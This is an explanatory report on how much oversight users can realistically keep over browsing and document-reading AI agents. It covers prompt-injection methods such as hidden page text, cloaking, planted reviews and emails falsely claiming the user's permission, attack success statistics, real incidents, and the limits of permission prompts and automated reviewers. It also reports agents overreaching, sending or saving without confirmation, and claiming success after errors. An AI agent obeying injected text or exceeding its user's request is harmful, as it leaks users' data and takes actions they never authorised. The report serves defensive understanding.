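# How much oversight of AI agents that read web pages and documents is realistic

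## What delegating reading and browsing involves, and what trust calibration means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system. For example, where a chatbot would answer a question about insurance, an agent can open the insurers' websites, fill in the forms and write the email. Examples include OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's browser Comet and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Much of what an agent reads is external content, meaning anything its user did not write, such as web pages, emails, shared documents and search results.

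A person who delegates reading to an agent does not see what the agent saw. Oversight is any human check, before, during or after the work, that can change the outcome. How much oversight an ordinary user can keep up, and what it would catch, depends on what happens between the instruction and the result.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user attaches a home insurance policy, types "compare three insurers, using my policy document, and draft an email", and goes off to do something else.

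The language model in an agent only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into searches, clicks and file operations. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the model as proposing actions, which the harness mediates before the environment changes.

The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's sentence into an input for the model. The model's first output is probably a request to open the policy. The harness opens it and adds the contents to the context, the working text that the model processes at each step. The context now includes the user's name, address, policy number and insured sum. The model then requests a web search, and the harness adds the results to the context too. The user named no insurers, so the agent picks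 three from the results, and that choice already determines much of the outcome.

Then the agent opens the first insurer's site. Prices, conditions, a cookie notice and customer reviews all enter its context. If the quote form requires a postcode and the year of construction, the agent may copy both from the policy into the form, which discloses personal data to the insurer. It repeats this on the other two sites, writes a comparison and saves a draft through a mail tool that may well be able to send it too.

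*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of shopping agents, formalizes this loop. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a screenshot or the code of a page. Its history is *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, where *x* is the user's task and the rest is everything observed and done so far. The next action is a function of that history: *a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ). So a sentence from the first insurer's page can still influence what the agent does on the third, at least while the harness keeps it in the context. The user's instruction is a dozen words in a history that may run to many thousands, nearly all written by other people.

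The user sees far less: the original request, usually some status messages, and at the end a comparison and a draft.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

A person reading an insurer's web page knows that its text isn't an instruction from their employer, but a language model makes that distinction much less clearly. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to type fragments of database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with a technique that stops the database from ever treating the contents of a form field as a command. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's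 system scores CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling it to approve the application, which the system treats as an instruction rather than as part of the CV.

Telephone companies once had the same problem. Their networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

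Developers label the text an agent reads to show whether it came from the user or from a tool. The labels help, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a text's source largely from how it sounds, even when the label gives a different source.

In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text or images in external content so that the agent follows them as if they were its user's instructions. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem, though training, labelling and detection all reduce it. He argues from how the models work, which shows only that the risk is above zero. Researchers measure the size of the risk as an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

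### The page the agent processes is not always the page a person sees

The agent may have received the insurer's page in a different form from the one its user would have seen. Vardanyan, who founded a company that operates such an agent, explains in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) that some agents work from screenshots and others from a text version of the page. The raw code is bulky (more than 100 lines for a single form field in his example), so many use the accessibility tree, a condensed description that browsers maintain for screen readers. It represents the same field in two lines. Search Engine Journal quotes OpenAI's advice that site owners label buttons and forms properly so that ChatGPT recognises what each one does.

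Both methods lose information. In Vardanyan's tests in late 2025, screenshot-based agents often missed small targets such as the days in a calendar (newer models may do better). The accessibility tree can omit the purpose of a button that nobody labelled, or fail to show that a dialog box covers the rest of the page. It is worse for security when the agent receives more than the user sees. White text on a white background and comments in the page's code are invisible to the user, but both can reach the model. The security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated this against Comet in 2025.

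The website may also send the agent different content from what it would send the user. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes *cloaking* as serving different content depending on who is visiting. A site may also do this without intending to deceive. Sites cannot reliably tell one person's assistant from a bulk scraper or a malicious bot, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), and they block all of them by default, so the agent may get an error page where the user would see a price.

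Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured some of these differences. They put unguessable codes into pages on their own servers, asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google about those pages, and logged the requests that arrived. The tests revealed several limits that the services' answers did not warn about. None of the services read content that appears only through JavaScript, the code many sites use to load material after a page opens. OpenAI's service dropped files in some formats after fetching them, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered from stored copies fetched for other users, so an answer could lag behind the real page by 30 minutes to more than a day.

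These services search for and fetch pages, which is simpler than driving a full browser. A full browser runs JavaScript, so an agent using one should at least miss less of the content that scripts load. But many assistants do their research the simpler way. In the insurance task, such an assistant could miss a premium because a script loads it, or an exclusion because it falls below the cut-off in a long set of conditions.

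### Four ways the task can go wrong

Prompt injection is the failure that always needs an attacker. Suppose a review on a comparison site contains an instruction aimed at AI assistants, and the agent follows it by entering the user's policy number in a form that a stranger controls. The user may notice nothing, because the comparison is still sound and the draft reads well. Wang and colleagues score the attacker's success separately from damage to the user's task because the first can happen without the second, an outcome they call "stealthy parasitism".

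Steering influences an agent's choices without giving it instructions. A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer visitors into a choice that serves the site. For example, an insurer's quote form might come with legal cover already ticked, and the agent leaves it ticked. False content can also steer an agent, such as when it recommends an insurer because of reviews that the insurer paid for. Neither case needs an attacker in the usual sense, only a business with an interest in the answer, and false content can be an honest mistake. The distinction between steering and prompt injection is blurry, though. Wang and colleagues treat a planted review that steers an agent towards one product as an injection, even if the user ends up with an acceptable purchase.

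An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for without an attacker causing it to, for example by sending an email when the user asked for a draft. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports this kind of behavior in a study where 20 computer science students each completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. In a schedule-planning task, eight of them were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

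Their email task is harder to classify. The scenario called for the agent to draft and send a message to a professor, but all 20 students objected that it sent the message without a preview or a confirmation step. One wrote that he had asked for the send himself and still expected the agent to stop first. Whether an agent has gone too far depends partly on expectations the user never typed.

Last, the agent may make a mistake and report success, even though no one has attacked or steered it. It might misread the excess on one policy, or fail to load the third insurer's page and fill the row with an old figure from elsewhere, then announce that the comparison is complete. For this reason, Zhu and Cai insist that verification should compare the actual state of things with what the user wanted, since asking the same model whether it succeeded only produces another self-report.

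### Trust, reliance and calibration

Nobody can verify every step, so at some point the user relies on the agent without checking. The standard account of when that is sensible is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors* that predates these agents by two decades. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do.

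Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Under-trust is the reverse, and its cost is lost usefulness; some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. (Lee and See call this "distrust". "Undertrust" is the word in newer work such as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025).)

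Attitudes are hard to observe, so researchers tend to count how often people follow a system's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are separate concepts which studies measure in largely the same way. Behaviour matters more than attitude to a user deciding whether to reread a draft. In this practical sense, trust calibration is the match between how far a user relies on a system and how reliable it is for that task. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses, the system must be reliable under the conditions the user meets, so a strong general feeling of confidence is not evidence of good or poor calibration.

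Lee and See also describe trust by its functional specificity. When specificity is low, a person trusts or distrusts the system as a whole ("I trust Claude", "I don't trust ChatGPT"). When it is high, their trust depends on the capability of each function. Trust in an agent should attach to a kind of task rather than to the product, because in one afternoon the same agent can summarise a policy that the user downloaded from their own insurer, browse the open web and operate a mailbox. These tasks differ in how much hostile or slanted text the agent reads, how visible a mistake would be and how much damage it could do. The description of the task has to include where the content comes from and the agent's reach, which is everything it can read, send, change or spend along the way. It also needs a date, because vendors replace the model behind a product, and a good record from the spring may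 not apply to the autumn version.

People seem to adjust their trust in an agent to the task. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, students rated their trust in OpenClaw at 3.95 out of 5 when it compared three internship offers and 3.10 when it handled email. Their wish to approve its actions beforehand was 2.50 for the internship comparison and 4.65 for email. Checking which file to submit as a final assignment was a high-stakes task, but it received ratings similar to those for harmless tasks, apparently because the students could check the file themselves before submitting it.

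But this shows only that trust varied. The study did not compare the ratings with a measured failure rate for each task, so it doesn't show whether 3.95 was too high. The sample was small and technically trained, and the agent compared offer letters that the researchers had written and put in a folder. Comparing insurers on the open web looks like the same task, but it exposes the agent to text from parties with a financial interest in the result.

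### Where a person can check

A user has five places to step in:

- before the work, by reviewing the agent's plan;
- before the work, by setting rules, for example that it may never send email;
- during the work, by answering permission prompts, each of which is a request that the user allow or refuse one action before it runs;
- during the work, by watching and interrupting;
- after the work, by checking the result against its sources.

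Timing limits what each of these checks can do. A plan usually exists before the agent has read any of the insurers' pages, so reviewing it cannot reveal an injection on one of them. Checking the finished draft can correct a wrong excess, but it comes too late to stop the agent from typing a policy number into a form. Permission prompts come at the right moment, but they suffer from habituation, which means people pay less attention to a signal that is repeated and nearly always harmless. Other safeguards need no human attention during the task. An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks another agent's actions, can take the user's place, and limiting what the agent can reach removes some actions altogether.

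Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely harm is in that kind of task, how likely the check is to catch it, and how much time and attention the check takes. The second of these is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions or errors that a reviewer stops or reports. If harm occurs with probability *p* and the catch rate is *c*, the remaining risk is *p* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose one task in 100 goes wrong, and a two-minute check catches 60% of those failures. Over 1,000 tasks, the check stops six of the ten harms and takes about 33 hours, or about five and a half hours for each harm stopped. That much time is worth spending to prevent a drained bank account, but not a clumsy sentence in a draft. The calculation also has to use the catch rate for the specific kind of failure. A user who checks the insurance comparison against the three websites may find most wrong prices, but won't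 find out that a policy number was leaked.

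## How often hostile content succeeds, and what that means for one user

The chance that a prompt injection harms someone depends on how often their agent reads hostile text and how often that text works. Several companies and universities have measured how often injections work, but hardly anyone has measured how often an ordinary user's agent encounters one.

### The Trajectory Labs test

The most encouraging recent figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic blog post from August. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluation company, to attack the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. Both agents are mainly programming tools, but Trajectory Labs connected them to a browser. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as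 successful if, outside a test, it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

Each agent ran with and without its safeguard, which is auto mode for Claude Code and Auto-review for Codex. Both safeguards rely on an automated reviewer, and auto mode also scans incoming text for hidden instructions.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
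|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no safeguard | about 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% (average) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic published the percentages, and the counts in the lower three rows are calculated from them (the 2,160 is correct only if the average covers the same three models). The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without any safeguard. That left about two attacks for auto mode to stop, so the test gives very little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate by about 70%.

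A user of ChatGPT Atlas or Claude's Chrome extension can't work out their own risk from this table. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser products. The attackers had also tuned their texts on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, whereas someone who wanted to attack Opus 5 would tune them on Opus 5. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may already be out of date.

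Anthropic also paid for the test, and its models did best. Keeping the scenarios secret stopped Anthropic from training on them, but a company is still more likely to publish a comparison that it wins.

### What the developers' system cards add

Anthropic and OpenAI include results from Gray Swan in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Gray Swan is a security company that collects injections from public competitions and runs them against many models. It estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

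Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that hostile content succeeded against that model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, used a set that included newer attacks and reports success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

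OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is worse than the one Anthropic published, so it is hard to blame Anthropic's sponsorship for the model's poor result in the Trajectory Labs test. Because the two companies used different sets of attacks, their figures don't show whether Astra or Opus 5 is safer.

OpenAI also ran an internal test, in which 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77%. But OpenAI uses the same kind of automated attacker to train its models and to test them, so attacks from a different source might succeed more often.

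The most relevant numbers for browsing come from a test Anthropic built itself. It consists of 129 web environments that its models never saw in training, with attacks by professional red-teamers (people whose job is to break a system before criminals do). Each attack gets ten attempts. The agent tested was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks.

| Model (with extended thinking) | Success rate, no safeguards | Environments broken at least once | Success rate, auto mode |
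|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The success rate of the same attacks ranges from under 1% to over 31% across one company's models, so a brand name is a poor guide to how resistant a model is. More powerful models aren't necessarily more resistant either. The safeguards make a much bigger difference here than in the Trajectory Labs test because there was more for them to stop. Anthropic always runs Cowork with some safeguards, so the second column describes the models rather than the product people use.

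These rates have probably fallen over time. In an earlier browser test with an attacker that adapted to the model, Anthropic measured 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards, though that test used different attacks.

Google is largely missing from these comparisons. Anthropic says in its card that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because that model was included in the competition that produced the attacks. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a third-party listing of scores on another benchmark, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.6%, GPT-5.3-Codex 27.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 10.7%. These scores are second-hand, and all three models have since had successors.

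### Why other tests find much higher rates

In the shopping test by Wang and colleagues, attacks placed in page content succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent. The researchers ran 3,168 attacked tasks in a working copy of an online shop. The attacker could write only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as in product reviews and details.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two browser tools, and both models are well behind current ones, which explains part of the gap. The two studies also defined success differently. Trajectory Labs counted irreversible harm to the user, while Wang and colleagues also counted harm to sellers, such as a manipulated rating, and sellers were the easiest targets. Even so, attacks on the user succeeded in roughly half of their runs, mostly without disrupting the user's own task.

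A single model's attack success rate depends heavily on the attacks, tools and safeguards in the test. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% on one attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark, 5.83% and 19.03% in Trajectory Labs' testing, and 52% in an experiment by OpenAI. In OpenAI's experiment, the agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as to disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the setup to provoke bad behaviour, but Astra followed none of the requests.

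### What zero successes can show

The true success rate can be above zero even when none of 720 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates it.

But Trajectory Labs got its 720 attacks by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If all ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 trials, with an upper bound of about 4%. Combining the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

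Successful attacks were strongly clustered in Anthropic's browser test. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, or about 48 out of 1,290. All of these successes fell in 11 of the 129 environments, where attacks worked in more than four out of ten attempts on average. If the successes had been independent, they would have spread over roughly 40 environments. In a separate test of agents that operate a whole computer screen, all of Opus 5's failures came from a single scenario out of 14.

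Accounting for this clustering refines the bound a little. If up to 4% of scenarios contain a working attack, and such an attack succeeds 44% of the time, as in the 11 environments, the upper bound per attempt is about 1.8%. This estimate is rough because the 44% comes from agents without safeguards, but it is more realistic than 0.4%.

All of these bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, not to methods that nobody had thought of when Trajectory Labs chose its scenarios. Willison (2026) reported such a case in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, less than three weeks after Anthropic's post. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. The attack targets programming work, but one new method can still matter more than the difference between 0.4% and 4%.

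### The argument that injection cannot be fully prevented

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no firm barrier between instructions and data. OpenAI has come to a similar conclusion. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, the company compares prompt injections to scams, which people can reduce but never eliminate.

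Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect barrier between instructions and data wouldn't solve the problem, because a harmful text need not contain an instruction. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should use this information if it is true, but if it is false, using it means paying a fraudster. A defence that ignores all such statements would also ignore real approvals.

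Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions the sender may share it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An attacker then only has to give a false answer to one of them, for example by claiming that the user gave permission.

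At its core, their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the claim is true and the action is right, while in the other, an attacker has made the claim up. Since the agent receives the same information in both situations, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

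The proof depends on the agent being unable to tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such pairs of situations always exist. An agent that can check a cryptographic signature, look the claim up in a trusted record or ask its user can escape the dilemma for that claim. They think attackers can invent unlimited new contexts, while each kind of verification covers only some of them.

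An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that this is compatible with the 0 of 720 result. They measured how often an incoming email could get an email assistant to send a reply when its user had asked it only to read and summarise. Ordinary test emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. Then they used the model behind the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the attacker too. They gave it the assistant's standing instructions and let it rewrite the emails in response to failures, in three series of up to 15 rounds for each of 150 scenarios. The success rate rose to 96.7%. The most common trick was to falsely claim that the user had already given permission, which the assistant had no way to verify. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

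The same agent can therefore have a very low or a very high attack success rate, depending on how much effort the attacker puts in. But the experiment's conditions favoured the attacker, who had many attempts, knew the assistant's instructions and targeted a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their victim's exact setup, and that repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices.

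The harm was also mild. An unwanted reply is much less serious than a leaked password, and the argument seems weakest when extended from one to the other. A rule against sending replies would block useful work, but an assistant can refuse every request to send a password to a stranger and lose almost nothing, because it almost never has a good reason to send one. The Trajectory Labs scenarios mostly involved actions like this, which are rarely legitimate. The argument is stronger for everyday actions that are sometimes right, such as replying, forwarding a document or paying an invoice. In the insurance task, a comparison site might claim that it needs the policy number to look up the user's no-claims discount, and some honest sites do need it for that.

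### How common injections are, and who has met one

The best-known figure for the live web comes from Google, which searched public archives of web pages and found 32% more malicious content of this kind in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*. This increase doesn't show how likely a user is to encounter such content, because it could be from 100 pages to 132 or from a million to 1.32 million. Even knowing the number of pages wouldn't be enough to estimate that likelihood, because agents mostly visit pages that rank well in search results, and an archive also holds millions that nobody reads.

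Some of these texts also have other targets. The same article cites Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which dates the first large-scale attacks it saw in the wild to late 2025. They included attempts to get past automated ad review and to extract the hidden instructions of commercial AI systems. Neither would necessarily hurt someone comparing insurers.

There seems to be no public count for email. Email also differs from the web because an attacker can send a message straight to a chosen inbox instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page.

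Confirmed cases of an ordinary user losing money or data to an injection are hard to find. The well-documented cases are flaws that researchers found in products that people were already using:

- In June 2025, researchers identified EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. According to ilSoftware.it, a specially written email could take effect when the user asked for a summary of their inbox. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.
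- Brave's researchers showed that a hidden comment on a Reddit page could lead Perplexity's Comet into the user's Gmail account. As Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* recounts, the user had only asked for a summary of the page.
- In August 2026 the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and it sent a message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account, as Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes. OpenAI had known of the findings since January and says that it has strengthened Atlas's protections this year.

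Zenity found more than 20 security problems in browser agents and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and rated Atlas the best protected of those it tested. These cases show that the attacks work on real products under realistic instructions, but not how many people they have harmed.

The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring, since security companies and journalists are looking for them. But a user has no reason to complain about an injection that leaves their task intact. Someone who finds a fraudulent charge three weeks later is more likely to suspect a stolen card than a product review their agent read.

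Hostile content can also cause harm without a prompt injection. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions that caused harm when carried out, for example because the page was a phishing site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a harmful action on 73.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs. On the phishing tasks, the figure was 75.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 57.8% for Opus 4.5. These are older models, and three runs give an agent three chances to fail. But phishing pages written for people are already common, and injection success rates don't count them.

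### From a test rate to a personal risk

Suppose that each hostile item an agent meets succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that one item fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent items all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of hostile items the agent encounters, not the number of pages it reads, nearly all of which are harmless. With *p* = 0.09%, the average for Claude models without a safeguard, an agent that encounters 100 hostile items has about a 9% chance of at least one attack succeeding. With *p* = 5.83%, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the chance is about 45% after only ten hostile items.

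The formula overestimates the risk if the items resemble each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked on that model 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas the formula predicts about that rate after only eight. Some attacks don't work on some agents, however often the attacker tries.

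A user who meets ten hostile items from ten unrelated attackers is closer to the independent case. But attackers copy each other. If a method like Rehberger's really worked 80% of the time and spread across the web, *p* would jump from a fraction of a percent to 80% for the agents it affects, and the chance of at least one success in two encounters would be 96%. The old test result would not apply to those agents until the developer fixed the weakness.

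To find *n*, a user would multiply the number of pages the agent reads by the share that are hostile. An agent that does 20 tasks a week and opens ten pages for each reads about 10,000 pages a year. The table shows its yearly risk for several assumed shares of hostile pages.

| Share of pages with a relevant injection | Hostile items per year (*n*) | Risk at *p* = 0.09% | Risk at *p* = 5.83% |
|---|---|---|---|
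| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | about 0.001% | about 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | about 0.01% | about 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.09% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 0.9% | about 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 9% | over 99% |

The share of hostile pages is by far the least known input. Tests narrow *p* down for particular attacks and products, but nothing published establishes whether a typical agent belongs in the top row or near the bottom. A successful attack isn't always serious, since the damage depends on what the agent can access and do.

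The share also varies by task. It is close to zero when the agent reads a policy from the user's own insurer and higher when it reads pages on the open web. In a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can raise *n* by sending another email.

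## Approving actions one at a time, and setting rules beforehand

A prompt injection that gets past the model still has to make the agent act, and many products ask the user to approve any action that could have significant consequences. These approval requests can also stop the agent from doing more than the user authorized. The protection they give depends on how often users catch bad actions.

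### How a permission prompt works

When the model requests an action, the harness can hold it until someone approves or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without asking, because reading changes nothing, but by default it needs the user's approval to run a command or modify a file. The harness runs the action if the user allows it, and otherwise reports the refusal to the model, which usually looks for another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design, so the user may have to refuse more than once.

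Many prompts also have a "don't ask again" button, which turns a single decision into a standing rule.

In the insurance task, an agent might ask for approval four times: before it submits each of the three quote forms and before it saves the draft. Programming requires far more approvals, and Anthropic says that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. In October 2026, it announced that most Claude apps would soon send these decisions to an automated reviewer by default.

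### Habituation

Habituation to warnings starts almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

In a three-week experiment, 102 students became less likely to reject risky phone apps as they kept seeing permission warnings. They downloaded and ranked apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built, and a warning before each download listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had quizzed them to check that they knew the list. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky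 apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, even though they saw just about five warnings a day. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell less, to 76%.

Browser security warnings provide evidence on a much larger scale. In the spring and early summer of 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users responded to more than 25 million of them. Users clicked through between 7% and 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing sites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, were less effective. Firefox users clicked through 33% of them and Chrome users 70%.

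People seem to ignore warnings partly because they see them so often. Chrome users clicked past the most common certificate error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked past the less common warning about an expired certificate 57% of the time, and took longer to do it. Many certificate warnings were also false alarms caused by badly configured servers, so ignoring them was often the right decision.

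Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't seem to help. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Hardly anyone opened the extra explanation. A clearer design that steered people towards the safe choice did help. When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning this way, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

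So people do respond to warnings that are rare and usually right. Permission prompts are frequent and nearly always concern harmless actions, which makes them more like Chrome's certificate warnings than its malware warnings. They are also a weaker signal than either, because a harness typically shows a prompt when an action belongs to a certain type, whereas a browser shows a warning when it has detected something wrong.

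### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a direct test of the catch rate in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.)

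Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers caught almost none of the commands it missed.

With this many people, the 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, at roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. The larger uncertainty is how closely the test resembles ordinary use.

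The testers had nothing of their own at stake, because they were working in a test environment where a destructive command would at worst have destroyed someone else's practice files. Browser research suggests that this matters a lot. In one laboratory test of Firefox's certificate warning, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory tests of that warning found that between 55% and 80% of people ignored it, compared with 33% of real users, who saw a slightly reworded version. People guarding their own files and money may therefore catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. But even at three times that rate, they would still approve more than half.

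Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers and the reviewer refused in this test. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

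Habituation may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that had already seen 50 may have included more careless people. The catch rate also fell in the app store experiment, which avoids this problem because it followed the same students for three weeks.

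### Interpreting the 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it.

If 20 of 1,000 requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the bad ones.

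More generally, let *d* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. The overall refusal rate is then:

*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*

Anthropic found that users refuse 3% of requests. That figure alone isn't enough to work out what share of requests are dangerous, how often users catch those, and how often they refuse harmless ones, but it does rule out some combinations. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and never refused a harmless one, 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is implausibly high. If the testers' catch rate is even roughly right for real users, most refusals must have other causes, such as a user preferring a different approach.

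An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate at 93%. The increase could mean that users are paying less attention or that newer models make fewer bad requests.
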